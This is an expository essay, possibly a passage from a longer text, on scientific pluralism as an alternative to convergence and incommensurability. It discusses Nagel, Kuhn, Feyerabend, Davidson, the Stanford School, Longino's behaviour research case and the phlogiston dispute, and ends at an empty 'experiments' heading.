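# Scientific pluralism as a third option between convergence and incommensurability

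## The two older answers: one final science, or sciences that cannot be compared

Scientific pluralism is the view that several accounts of the same part of the world, or several ways of studying it, can be worth keeping, even permanently. Philosophers developed it into an explicit programme mostly in the second half of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), but the question behind it is older. Suppose two communities study the same things and classify them with different concepts, yet both make predictions that come true and have recipes that work. How are their two sciences related?

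One answer is convergence, the view that successful inquirers, whoever they are, approach one true account of the world. The two sciences are then something like early drafts of the same book. The other answer is incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between two theories, because their concepts, problems or standards differ. In its strong version, neither community can properly judge the other's science, or even quite understand it. (Hardly any philosopher has held the strong version without qualification, and that includes the two who made the word famous.)

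### Convergence and the argument from success

Convergence usually comes as part of scientific realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* entry describes realism, in general terms, as the view that our best theories give true or roughly true descriptions of a world that does not depend on our minds, including the parts of it that nobody can see. Its best-known defence is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that every philosophy except realism would "make the success of science a miracle". For example, astronomers predict eclipses years ahead, which would be an astonishing fluke if their theory were badly wrong about what is up there.

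Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, turns the remark into an argument. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact. A certain theory keeps predicting correctly, and the best explanation of this fact is that the theory is true. So it is reasonable to believe that the theory is true. The conclusion is modest, because a reasonable belief can still turn out false. It also covers only theories that have not been refuted, since nobody can explain a refuted theory's partial success by saying that the theory is true.

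Critics have attacked the claim that truth best explains a theory's success. Bas van Fraassen, a leading opponent of realism, compared theories to organisms: the unsuccessful ones die out, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones succeed. This explains the success of the survivors as a group, but not why a particular theory works, which is what the realist was asking. A second objection concerns base rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a medical test that never misses a sick person but wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand is ill, about a hundred healthy people test positive for every sick one, so almost everyone who tests positive is healthy. Success is likewise a poor sign of truth if true theories are rare among all the theories people might try, and nobody has an independent way of finding out how rare they are. John Worrall,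 a realist of a kind, replies that the realist's argument was never about probabilities. Larry Laudan drew a third objection from history, listing theories that succeeded but that scientists later rejected as false.

Even if all these objections failed, the convergentist argument about the two communities would have a further gap. If both communities have roughly true theories, the theories cannot flatly contradict each other, because there is only one world. But a street map and a geological map of the same city do not contradict each other either, and nobody expects them to merge. To get from two true theories to one, a convergentist needs some way of joining them.

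### Joining theories by reduction

Philosophers have studied reduction more than any other way of joining theories. Reduction means deriving the laws of one theory from another, with the first theory's terms defined in the second's. Ernest Nagel gave the classic account in 1961, and the usual example is the theory of heat.

Take *N* molecules of mass *m* in a cubic box of side *L*. A molecule that moves at speed *v*ₓ towards one wall bounces off, crosses the box and is back after a time 2*L*/*v*ₓ. Each bounce gives the wall a momentum of 2*mv*ₓ, so the average force from this molecule is *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Add up the forces from all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall, *L*², and the pressure *p* times the volume *V* comes to *Nm* times the average of *v*ₓ². The molecules move equally in all three directions, so that average is a third of the average of the full speed squared. In terms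 of the mean kinetic energy *E* (the average of ½*mv*²) this gives

*pV* = (2/3)*NE*.

The law that experimenters had found for gases is *pV* = *NkT*, where *T* is temperature and *k* is a constant. It cannot be deduced from the premises so far, because none of them mentions temperature. Nagel therefore added "bridge laws", which link the vocabularies of the two theories. Here the bridge law is *E* = (3/2)*kT*, and substituting it into the formula above gives the gas law.

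Philosophers still argue about this example, although it looks like a complete success and teachers often use it. Kuipers, in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, points out that an equation can be read in either direction, so this bridge law would also justify a "reduction" of the molecular theory to the theory of heat. He also considers the objection that a bridge law should identify one thing with another, whereas this one only correlates two quantities. In response, he starts from a different identity, that two bodies being in thermal equilibrium is the same thing as their having equal mean kinetic energy. Needham (2009) defends part of Nagel's account but still concludes that gas temperature does not reduce to average molecular kinetic energy once the reducing theory includes every condition that the derivation needs.

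If even the main example of reduction is in dispute, the prospects for reduction in the rest of science are not great. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* entry reports wide agreement that we should not expect reduction to unify science in general any time soon. The remaining principle is that scientists should carry out reductions where they can. A convergentist can accept this, since convergence is a claim about where inquiry ends up, but for now the expected merger of the sciences is mostly unrealized.

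### No common measure

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure, because no unit goes into both a whole number of times. They can still be compared, since the diagonal is longer than the side. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Thomas Kuhn spent decades reminding readers that "incommensurable" had never meant "incomparable".

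Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend brought the word "incommensurability" into general use in the philosophy of science in 1962, Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Feyerabend in a long essay on explanation and reduction. Kuhn meant several things by it. One was that a scientific revolution, in which one paradigm (a shared framework of concepts, methods and model solutions) replaces another, changes which problems scientists think they have to solve and what they accept as a solution. Followers of Aristotle and of Descartes expected any theory of motion to explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's did not, and at first many rejected it for that reason. Once Newton's theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating the question as a scientific one. The question returned to physics with general relativity, which provided an answer.

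Later writers call this "Kuhn loss". The winning paradigm does not solve every problem that the old one solved well, so some knowledge is lost. The Newton case is awkward for both sides. Physicists eventually got their answer, which supports convergence, but they went more than two centuries without it. Kuhn considered such losses a normal by-product of progress. In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (2016), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang questions why the arrival of a new paradigm should mean discarding the old one, along with everything it did well. Chang reads Kuhn as a monist on this point, like many working scientists. Monism is the view that each field of science should aim at one complete account built on one set of principles, and Kuhn thought that normal science had room for only one paradigm per field.

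Revolutions also change what words mean. Ptolemy, whose astronomy put the earth at the centre, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Both counted Mars. So when a Copernican says that planets go round the sun, he is not quite denying anything Ptolemy said, because the two use "planet" for different, though overlapping, collections of things.

Feyerabend's notion was narrower and more logical. Two theories are incommensurable when neither implies the other and no prediction from one can formally agree with or contradict a prediction from the other, because the theories give the words different meanings. To a follower of Aristotle, "The ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the centre of the earth. One of Feyerabend's examples was temperature,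 where reduction looked strongest. If the word means one thing in the older theory of heat and another in the molecular theory, then Nagel's bridge law produces a new concept that keeps the old name.

Another of Feyerabend's arguments against Nagel, borrowed from Karl Popper, does not depend on any theory of meaning. If the old theory followed from the new one, the new one could never predict anything that contradicts the old. Yet a better theory usually corrects its predecessor somewhere. Nagel's defenders answer that what follows from the new theory is a close approximation to the old one. For gases this seems good enough, but it means that scientists derive a revised version of the old theory, made using the new one.

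Kuhn wrote in 1962 that communities with incommensurable theories work "in different worlds", and admitted that he could not explain the phrase any further. Feyerabend was clearer, and less extreme than his reputation suggests. Scientists knew about Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, long before anyone saw that it contradicted the classical theory of heat. Feyerabend argued that nobody could have seen this from inside that theory. Einstein first had to derive quantitative predictions of the motion from the molecular theory, and Jean Perrin had to confirm them. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome incommensurable rivals to an accepted theory, because a rival can reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden. A person may use both sets of concepts, but not in the same argument. This view is already a kind of pluralism, and it requires people who can work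 with both theories.

### Davidson's objection

The most influential attack on the strong version targeted the idea of a conceptual scheme, a whole system of categories through which people take in the world. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, assumed that whoever has a scheme has a language, and that people whose languages translate into each other can share a scheme. A wholly different scheme would therefore be a wholly untranslatable language, but it is unclear why we should call such a thing a language rather than noise.

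Defenders of conceptual schemes explain them in one of two ways. The first is that a scheme *organises* the world, or experience. Davidson replied that only a number of separate things can be organised. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if asked to organise the closet and leave the shoes and shirts alone. If speakers of a foreign language sort shoes and shirts, we have those things in common with them and can start translating.

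Alternatively, the scheme might *fit* the evidence. But a theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is a true theory, so the rival scheme would be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson thought we could not make sense of this phrase, for a reason that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. To say what it is for a foreign sentence to be true, we write something like "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white". Here "snow is white" translates the French sentence. Without a translation, we would have nothing to write after "if and only if", and no other way to understand what truth in that language would be.

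Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about total failure of translation. One might object that people can recognize success without translating anything. A traveller who cannot read a foreign almanac might notice that the same mark appears next to every night when the moon goes dark, but in noticing this the traveller has translated a word.

Partial failure of translation is a harder case. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the handsome yawl. The friend has either mistaken the boat or uses "yawl" in an unusual way, and we can only decide which by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. Davidson called this assumption charity and held that interpreters have to make it. It lets us make sense of local breakdowns in translation, but he denied that these add up to a different conceptual scheme, because no evidence could force us to attribute the difference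 to concepts rather than beliefs. His argument does not support convergence either, since he added that if we cannot make sense of saying that schemes differ, we cannot make sense of saying that everyone shares one.

### Kuhn's later answer

Davidson had teased Kuhn for describing the science of the past so well in present-day English. Melogno (2020) recounts that Kuhn answered Davidson and Putnam in 1983 by distinguishing between interpreting a theory and translating it. Kuhn argued in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) that historians can and must interpret an old theory, but that they cannot translate it into the later language and do not need to. On this view, a good history of Ptolemy's astronomy teaches readers to use "planet" as Ptolemy did, without supplying a modern word that means the same.

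Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, made the idea more exact by locating the problem in terms for kinds of thing. Under his "no-overlap principle", two kinds can share members only if one contains the other. No dog is also a cat, for example, and people who met an animal that was both would have to redraw part of their classification, not just add a word. Where two communities' classifications cut across each other, neither can translate the other's statements about the kinds involved. Kuhn's everyday example was "the cat sat on the mat". French has *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and more, and a French speaker can find a sentence that fits any particular case, but no single French sentence covers all and only the cases that the English one covers.

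A Copernican can list the bodies Ptolemy called planets (the sun, the moon, Mars and so on), which is enough for talking about Ptolemy but not for using his term in astronomy. Kind terms carry expectations about how things behave, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and somebody who put both the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds into one working vocabulary would expect the sun to obey two sets of laws.

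So the remedy is to learn the second language and keep it separate from the first. Kuhn says this produces "bilinguals, not translators", and a bilingual must always remember which community the conversation belongs to. The vocabularies must still overlap substantially, or the learner would have nowhere to begin. Kuhn thus concedes Davidson's point about total incommensurability but maintains that parts of two vocabularies can be incommensurable. Scholars disagree about whether this was a retreat. McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start and that the later version does not weaken it.

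The other new element was a comparison with the origin of species. Kuhn observed that there are usually more specialties after a revolution than before. Physical chemistry and molecular biology each grew up where two fields overlapped, and people hailed them as reunifications of science, but each became another separate field with its own journals, societies and vocabulary. Kuhn came to think, "with much reluctance", that more powerful tools require this splitting, and that barriers to communication may help knowledge grow much as barriers to interbreeding help species form. He thought a determined push for unity might even do harm.

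Kuhn's view is far from convergence, but it is not yet what Chang wants, because Kuhn's diversity lies mostly between specialties, each with its own vocabulary and its own phenomena. Whether one field could keep two vocabularies for the same phenomena is a separate question.

### Three questions

The debate treats three separate questions as one: whether inquiry will end in a single theory, whether theories can be translated into each other, and whether people who work with one theory can use the results of another.

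| | One theory in the end? | Translatable? | Results usable across the divide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Yes | Yes, by reduction, apart from whatever turns out to be error | Yes, and the truer theory explains why the other works |
| Strong incommensurability | No | No | No, short of conversion |
| Pluralism | Perhaps in some fields; there is no general need for it | In part, and it varies from case to case | Often, and this is one reason to keep both |

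Convergentists have a stronger explanation than people tend to notice for why scientists use two theories side by side. J. J. C. Smart, whom Musgrave quotes, imagined a sixteenth-century astronomer who believes Copernicus but still calculates with Ptolemy's system. This astronomer can prove that the two systems give almost the same predictions, and so knows why the false one is useful. For example, Mars seems at times to drift backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's system, this happens because the earth, on its yearly trip round the sun, overtakes Mars. In Ptolemy's system, the earth stands still, but Mars moves on an extra circle, which reproduces the effect. So the use of two theories side by side is no evidence against convergence. A pluralist has to show that the second theory is worth keeping even after somebody has explained its success in terms of the first.

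Pluralists usually compare theories to maps. Each theory or model represents some features of its subject and leaves out others, depending on what people want it for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with a modest realism. Sometimes the partial pictures can be combined. Astrophysicists, for example, have modelled the puzzling features of a radio source one at a time and then combined the models. This is why pluralists have no single answer to the question of whether there is one final theory.

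The three answers also need not go together. Feyerabend rejected both a final theory and translation between theories, yet he thought scientists should use each theory to test the other. The later Kuhn rejected both too, but he limited the failure of translation to the places where the vocabularies clash, and he relied on people who had learned both vocabularies to carry ideas across. Pluralism has the most to prove on the question of use. If scientists could use nothing from one science in the other, keeping both would only mean keeping two isolated communities. But if they could transfer everything without loss, a convergentist would reasonably ask why the two still count as separate sciences.

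## From the disunity of science to the pluralist stance, 1974–2006

Many philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s thought the sciences formed a hierarchy, with physics at the bottom, followed by chemistry, biology, psychology and social science. They thought that somebody with enough computing power could, in principle, derive each science from the one below it. Most philosophers of science gave up this view over the following decades. Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions contributed to the change, but the main arguments were about sciences that exist at the same time.

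The older slogan "unity of science" was looser than the reductionism that Nagel and others developed after the war. Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, which made the slogan famous. In 1938 he wrote that nobody could yet derive the laws of biology from those of physics, and he left open whether anybody ever would (Suppes 1981, *The Plurality of Science*). Otto Neurath, a core organiser of the unity of science movement, preferred to picture the sciences as a mosaic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The critics were therefore mostly attacking the stricter postwar reductionism.

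### Fodor on money, Suppes on computers

The philosopher Jerry Fodor published the best-known argument against the ladder in 1974. It starts from an economic law, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. If full-weight silver coins and debased ones have the same face value, people hoard the full-weight coins and spend the others. To reduce this law to physics by Nagel's method, we need a bridge law that links "money" to some physical term. But money can be silver, paper, shells or a record in a bank's computer, and Fodor argued that the physical descriptions of such things "have nothing in common". Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

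A reductionist could write a very long bridge law stating that something is money if and only if it is silver of such a shape, or paper with such markings, or a shell of such a type, and so on. Fodor replied that physics has laws about silver and laws about paper, but none about silver-or-paper-or-shells. Replacing "money" in Gresham's law with this list may produce a true statement, but not a law of physics. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. He claimed only that economists group these events in a way that physicists have no use for.

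Jaegwon Kim later objected that this argument may prove too much. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so there are no real laws of jade, only laws of each mineral. Similarly, if the various kinds of money had nothing relevant in common, it would be unclear why one law should hold for all of them. The easy answer is that people treat all money alike, but that answer comes from psychology, where the same problem arises. A reductionist might also settle for reducing a law separately for each kind of realiser. Tahko, in *Unity of Science*, concludes that a modest unity of science survives multiple realisation and is compatible with pluralism.

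Fodor's argument also allows each science to have a single complete theory. Economics, for example, could have one that nobody can derive from physics. A monist, who wants one account per field, can therefore accept Fodor's argument.

Patrick Suppes, who had been Nagel's doctoral student, went further in an address to the Philosophy of Science Association in the late 1970s. He argued in turn against the reduction of language, of subject matter and of method. The languages of the sciences, he said, are diverging. As evidence he quoted a passage on nerve cells that nobody outside the neighbouring disciplines could follow, although it came from a journal meant to explain the field to outsiders. He considered experimental language even harder for outsiders than theoretical language, because a philosopher can learn to read theoretical papers in quantum mechanics more easily than reports of experiments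 in any developed branch of physics. He argued that methods differ just as much, and that specialists in one part of physics cannot properly read detailed accounts of the methods used in another.

On subject matter, Suppes made a point similar to Fodor's. A computer built from vacuum tubes can run the same program as one built from semiconductors, so the physics of the parts is no help in understanding what the program does. Suppes also argued that the problems of chemistry can't be solved by direct computation from quantum mechanics because the combinations multiply too fast, much as no computer could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation. This is the weakest of the arguments, because chemists calculate a great deal from quantum mechanics by approximation.

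Suppes ends the address by arguing that even if every new theory improves on the one it replaces, science need not be converging on anything. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on also increase at every step, but they never approach a limit. This is correct, but the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on increases at every step too, and it approaches 1. So Suppes has shown that steady progress is not evidence for convergence, but it is not evidence against convergence either.

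### The Stanford School

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the loose group known as the Stanford School to this address by Suppes, who taught at Stanford. The group included John Dupré, Nancy Cartwright, Peter Galison and Ian Hacking.

Dupré concluded from his work on classification that there are many ways of sorting living things, each of which picks out real similarities. He called this view "promiscuous realism". Cooks sort plants by flavour, gardeners by flower and botanists by descent, and the groupings cut across each other. For a long time botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping of little use to cooks. Biologists also disagree about what a species is. If a species is a population whose members interbreed, then organisms that reproduce without sex belong to none, so people who study bacteria need another definition.

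Kuhn's no-overlap principle keeps overlapping kinds like these out of any single vocabulary. Dupré's examples suggest that people manage them more easily than Kuhn feared. A botanist who cooks needs little effort to remember which community a conversation belongs to. But the difference between the two classifications matters little here, since nobody makes predictions in which the botanist's lilies and the cook's onions have to obey the same laws.

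Cartwright challenged the idea that the laws of physics hold everywhere. Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration from the force on it, and physicists have good formulas for some forces, such as gravity or the pull of a spring. But they have no formula for the total force on a banknote blowing across a city square, an example Cartwright took from Neurath, and they cannot say where it will land. Most people assume that such a force exists and that the second law covers the banknote too, but Cartwright thought this was an article of faith, because the evidence for the law comes from laboratories, planets and other well-behaved systems. The title of *The Dappled World* (1999) describes the alternative, a world that is strictly ordered in some places and unruly in others.

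The obvious reply is that failing to predict something doesn't show that no law governs it. The banknote's motion would be easy to predict without the air, and we have no sign that the laws of mechanics stop applying in air. Cartwright still has a point about evidence, because a law's success in the laboratory supports it there, and we need some further reason to extend it to the square. Convergentists think the law's success everywhere else is reason enough, and it is hard to see what observation could settle the disagreement.

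If sciences have their own languages, methods and patches of order, it is puzzling that they cooperate so well. Galison, a historian of physics, offered an explanation in *Image and Logic* (1997). Anthropologists have described peoples who trade regularly although they disagree about what the goods mean, or even about what counts as a fair exchange. They need only agree on which goods to exchange for which. Galison called the places where scientists cooperate in this way "trading zones".

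One example is the mass of the electron. In the first years of the twentieth century Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had quite different theories of it. Abraham thought the mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while in Einstein's theory the way it changes with speed follows from general facts about space and time. On the strong view of incommensurability they were not even talking about the same thing. Yet all of them agreed that Walter Kaufmann's measurements of how far electric and magnetic fields bend the path of a fast electron could count for or against their theories. (At first the measurements seemed to favour Abraham. Later ones went the other way.)

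Trading partners also develop a simplified shared language, like the pidgins of real traders. Sometimes the pidgin grows into a full language with its own speakers. After the Second World War, physicists, mathematicians and bomb designers who simulated random processes on early computers at first shared only a jargon, but eventually formed a new specialty. Galison thus explains how people can use results across a divide without first agreeing on a theory, but not whether the divide will last.

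### What the pluralist stance says

In 2006 Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and C. Kenneth Waters published *Scientific Pluralism*, a collection of essays, and tried in their introduction, "The Pluralist Stance", to state what such arguments amount to. They began by defining the opponent. Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, quotes the definition, which has five theses:

1. The ultimate aim of a science is one complete account of the world, or of the part that this science investigates, based on one set of fundamental principles.
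2. The world is such that an account of this kind could, at least in principle, describe or explain it completely.
3. There are, at least in principle, methods that would produce the account if people followed them correctly.
4. We should accept or reject methods of inquiry according to whether they can produce it.
5. We should judge particular theories and models largely by whether they provide it, or come close.

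The definition is broader than it might seem. It concerns "a science", so someone who follows Fodor and expects no reduction to physics can still be a monist about economics. Because it includes the phrase "in principle", a monist may also agree with everything pluralists report about science as it is now. The fourth and fifth theses matter most in practice, because they give a monist on a grant committee a reason to reject a method that works well but could never lead to the complete account.

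The editors define pluralism negatively, as the view that there are no definitive arguments for monism and that having many approaches in a field "does not necessarily constitute a deficiency". They treat whether some part of the world requires several accounts as an empirical question, which people can answer only from the results of research on that part. They therefore don't claim that every field needs several accounts. The tides may require one and aggression several. Cartwright and Dupré, by contrast, describe the world in general as disorderly.

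The editors do give one general argument. It starts from the point of the map comparison, that two partial representations can differ and both be correct. A monist can accept this and add that the correct ones must fit together somehow. The editors reply that nobody is entitled to assume this in advance. To explain anything, scientists have to "parse" its causes, picking out some as relevant and treating the others as background. Accounts that parse the causes differently may contradict each other, even though each works well alone.

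By that standard, the editors exclude several people who call themselves pluralists. Sandra Mitchell expects biologists to integrate, case by case, their different models of something like an ant colony. Philip Kitcher, at least in earlier work, required that any true statement in one scheme have a true translation in the others. The editors call these "modest" pluralisms and find them hard to distinguish from a sophisticated monism, because the different accounts can still be reconciled.

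At the other extreme is Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes". As Ross explains, the editors think that science succeeds because it has constraints, so an approach must be justified by its results. They place Dupré close to Feyerabend's position. They say that if every classification that serves somebody's interests is as good as any other, promiscuous realism is hard to distinguish from radical relativism, the view that claims are justified only relative to standards, none of which is absolutely right. This is a little unfair to Dupré, who requires classifications to track real similarities.

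### Longino's case: research on behaviour

Longino's chapter in the volume provides the kind of evidence the editors look for by comparing ways of studying why some people are aggressive or antisocial. *Knowledge for What?* (Longino 2012) updates the comparison. Nearly all the researchers agree that genes, brains and upbringing play a part, but they disagree about which matters most and how to measure it.

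Quantitative behaviour geneticists study how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic variation. One study compared questionnaire answers from 331 pairs of twins who grew up together and 71 pairs who grew up apart, and estimated the heritability of antisocial behaviour at 0.8, meaning that genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in that population. Estimates from other twin studies range from 0 to 0.84. Molecular geneticists look for particular genes instead. They found, for example, that 14 men in a Dutch family with a history of aggressive episodes shared a variant in the region that codes for MAOA, an enzyme that helps process the neurotransmitter serotonin.

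Neurobiologists start from the brain. In a study of ten subjects and five controls, Emil Coccaro's team blocked the subjects' serotonin receptors, gave everyone a drug that imitates serotonin, and measured a hormone the body releases in response. The results pointed to the receptors rather than to how much serotonin the body makes. Social researchers compare people's circumstances. Cathy Widom and colleagues compared 416 adults with a record of childhood abuse to 283 without one. In the first group, 13.5% had a diagnosis of antisocial personality, compared with 7.1% in the second.

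Longino draws the possible causes as a grid, with boxes for genes, conditions in the womb, physiology, brain structure, family, income and so on. Researchers using each approach fill in some boxes and make an assumption about the others.

| Approach | Where it looks for causes | What it assumes about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative genetics | Genetic relatedness, and an environment divided into what siblings share and what they don't | It is an effect of the genes, or it varies at random |
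| Molecular genetics | Particular gene variants | It may interact with the genes, but the studies do not measure it |
| Neurobiology | Brain structure, hormones, neurotransmitters | It may shape the brain, and it did so before the behaviour began |
| Social research | Family, school, income and similar circumstances | People are biologically alike, or their genetic differences average out |

Heritability depends on the population. If every child in a country had the same upbringing, all the remaining differences would be genetic and heritability would be 100%, however much upbringing mattered. So it would be a mistake to take the 80% from the twin study and look to social research for the other 20%.

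To illustrate the difficulty with made-up numbers, suppose that a person's aggression score is a genetic factor multiplied by an upbringing factor, and that each factor is either 1 or 3. The four possible scores are then 1, 3, 3 and 9. A geneticist who studies only well-treated children (upbringing factor 1) finds that the gene makes a difference of 2 points, while one who studies only mistreated children (upbringing factor 3) finds a difference of 6. Likewise, a social researcher who holds the genetic factor fixed finds that upbringing makes a difference of 2 or 6. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is 8, but adding the geneticist's and the social researcher's findings gives 4 if both held the other factor at 1, and 12 if both held it at 3. Adding 2 and 6 gives the right total, but we have no basis for deciding which factor should get the 6.

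In the made-up example, anyone can find the formula once both factors are measured in the same people, which is the remedy a monist will propose. Longino argues that in the real case the approaches do not even share a list of what there is to measure. For example, a geneticist who studies relatedness counts conditions in the womb as part of the environment, while a social researcher treats them as part of the biological background and leaves them out of the analysis. "Environment" is therefore a different quantity in each study, and each side can truthfully say that the other has missed something.

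Some researchers have tried to combine the different approaches in a single account. Developmental systems theory treats the organism and its surroundings as one system with inseparable causes. Longino thinks something like this is probably true, but testing it against the other approaches would require measuring every factor and interaction at once, which is beyond current methods. Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt developed a narrower model, which covers specific disorders rather than behaviour in general. They found much higher rates of disorder among people with both a certain gene variant and a certain stressful experience than among people with only one of the two, and proposed that the gene and the experience act on the same part of the nervous system. In 2009 a meta-analysis cast doubt on one of the model's main supports, the link between the gene and depression.

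Still, Caspi and Moffitt built on findings from both genetics and social research, which people in wholly isolated sciences could not do. They could use the findings together even though nobody could simply add them. For practical purposes, Longino recommends choosing an approach by the kind of intervention people have in mind. We need social research to compare two programmes for abused children, for example, and neurobiology to find a drug target.

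Longino's case shows that the results did not fit together at the time, and why. It does not show that they never will, and Longino leaves open that a future approach might do better. The four groups also may not be studying the same thing. Their evidence includes questionnaire answers, hormone levels and psychiatric diagnoses, and Potochnik, reviewing Longino's 2013 book on the subject, *Studying Human Behavior*, notes that even the conceptions of the phenomena vary. If "aggression" means something different in each field, the accounts are no more rivals than a street map and a geological map, and a monist can accept them all.

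### Waters on genes

Waters's chapter is about biologists who explain organisms through their genes. Critics, including supporters of developmental systems theory, say that these explanations leave out too much and that a fuller theory should replace them. Waters agrees that they leave out a great deal but denies that this is a reason to replace them. A difference in one gene explains why some fruit flies have white eyes and others red, provided the flies are otherwise alike. It does not explain how a fly builds an eye, but that is a flaw only if one expects a complete account of the organism.

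Waters argues, as Farrell (2023) describes it in *Causal selection in context*, that genes get so much more attention than other causes because gene-centred biology is a research programme driven by its methods. Biologists have excellent tools for altering genes, so they keep using and extending those tools, and a cause that they can manipulate precisely is a good place to start investigating almost anything else. This explains the success of the approach without assuming that genes are the most important cause of everything.

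Waters argues that the gene-centred approach succeeded, and that it can count as successful only if we do not take it for a complete view of the organism, so we should not take it for one. Ross points out that a critic could accept the same conditional but argue that the approach is presented as a complete view and therefore failed. Choosing between these conclusions requires a standard of success that does not already favour one side. The laboratory record helps Waters's case, because the techniques work whatever anyone thinks of the larger view.

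### Hull and other critics

David Hull, a philosopher of biology who reviewed the volume, remembered reading Nagel's book as a student and finding that realism, nominalism and the other positions became hard to tell apart once their defenders had refined them enough. Pluralism and monism gave him the same impression. The editors partly concede this when they discuss modest pluralism. They could answer with theses four and five, because a monist and a pluralist should treat a useful but partial method differently. But a monist who sees completion as a distant hope, and meanwhile judges methods by their results, will act as a pluralist does.

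Hull also took up an objection from the contributor Esther-Mirjam Sent that pluralists seem to think only their own view of pluralism is right. The editors anticipated this objection. They ask whether consistency obliges them to be pluralists about philosophical concepts too, such as cause, theory and explanation, and reply, "We think it does". That answer is consistent, but it leaves them unable to say that monism is simply wrong, which they may not mind, since their official claim is only that nobody has proved monism.

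Critics also questioned the evidence. Case studies have to be detailed if they are to decide the question, and Hull thought that four of the papers were detailed enough, but not Longino's. He also doubted that serious alternatives are common in science. Carla Fehr mentions in her chapter that biologists have proposed more than twenty explanations of why sex evolved, but she examines three. Ed Brandon, reviewing the book in 2007, did not see why even those three needed a pluralist reading. In the first, sex helps a population keep ahead of its parasites; in the second, it stops harmful mutations from piling up; and in the third, it lets organisms repair damaged DNA. All three could be true at once. Fehr argued that each explanation obscures what the others bring out, and Brandon answered that each one merely ignores those things. He saw no need for pluralism in Waters's case either, because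 he thought a more comprehensive biology would simply incorporate what the geneticists found.

The editors' text allows a reply to Brandon. The editors say nobody may assume that a more comprehensive account could absorb the others, and Brandon does not produce such an account. But Fehr does not show that one is impossible, either. Under the negative definition of pluralism, an undecided case counts for the pluralist, which makes the position easy to defend but rather less exciting. It cannot have helped that the volume had no contributor who defended unity, as Amy Ione noted in another 2007 review.

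Hull's last worry was that pluralism would slow research. Scientists tend to be monists about their own favourite hypotheses, and he thought science would slow down appreciably if philosophers talked them out of it. Ross adds historical support from the years around 1920 to 1950, when biologists joined genetics to the theory of evolution. R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of the mathematical theory, treated their differences over what drives adaptation as a conflict to fight out, which pushed them to improve their arguments. Hull advised looking at the state of the field, and suggested that a bit of monism might help where respectable theories are plentiful. Yet he also found the book too timid, since he had long explained scientific change as a process of selection, which needs variation. Waters had written that scientists must be "tolerant of diversity", and Hull replied that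 diversity deserves more than tolerance. Hasok Chang later made much the same complaint.

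## Phlogiston or oxygen: is water an element?

Hasok Chang thinks that scientists should actively keep several approaches going in each field, and he came to this view by studying the phlogiston theory. The theory explains burning by an inflammable substance, phlogiston, which escapes from things as they burn. In the 1770s and 1780s the Parisian chemist Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning things instead take in a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. Chang went through the evidence that is usually said to have refuted phlogiston, and could not convince himself that the theory was simply wrong, or even the worse of the two.

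Much of the quarrel depended on whether water was an element. Nearly everyone had thought it was, and the phlogistonists' best defence against Lavoisier was to maintain that view.

### What phlogiston explained

A metal heated in air turns into a dull, crumbly powder, which chemists called a calx. (Rust is a calx of iron.) The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl, who introduced phlogiston around 1700, thought this "calcination" was a kind of burning in which the metal gives up its phlogiston. If so, adding phlogiston to a calx should restore the metal. On this theory, charcoal must be rich in phlogiston because it burns very well, and smelters had long turned ores into metal by heating them with charcoal. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, describe one of Stahl's own examples. Melted tin gets a coat of ash, but stirring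 in a little oil or tallow turns the ash back into tin.

The theory also explained why a flame goes out in a closed jar (air can hold only so much phlogiston) and why metals are so alike (they all contain phlogiston).

The phlogiston theory had a known problem with weight. In 1772 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general get heavier when they turn into calx, which is odd if they are losing phlogiston. An earlier chemist had suggested that phlogiston makes things lighter, and a critic replied that this would set all the astronomers against him. In 1774 Lavoisier heated metals in closed vessels and found that they gained about as much weight as the air they had absorbed. Most phlogistonists then sensibly answered that the metal loses phlogiston but also takes in something from the air. So the weight gain did not settle the dispute, and the argument moved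 on to gases.

### The experiments

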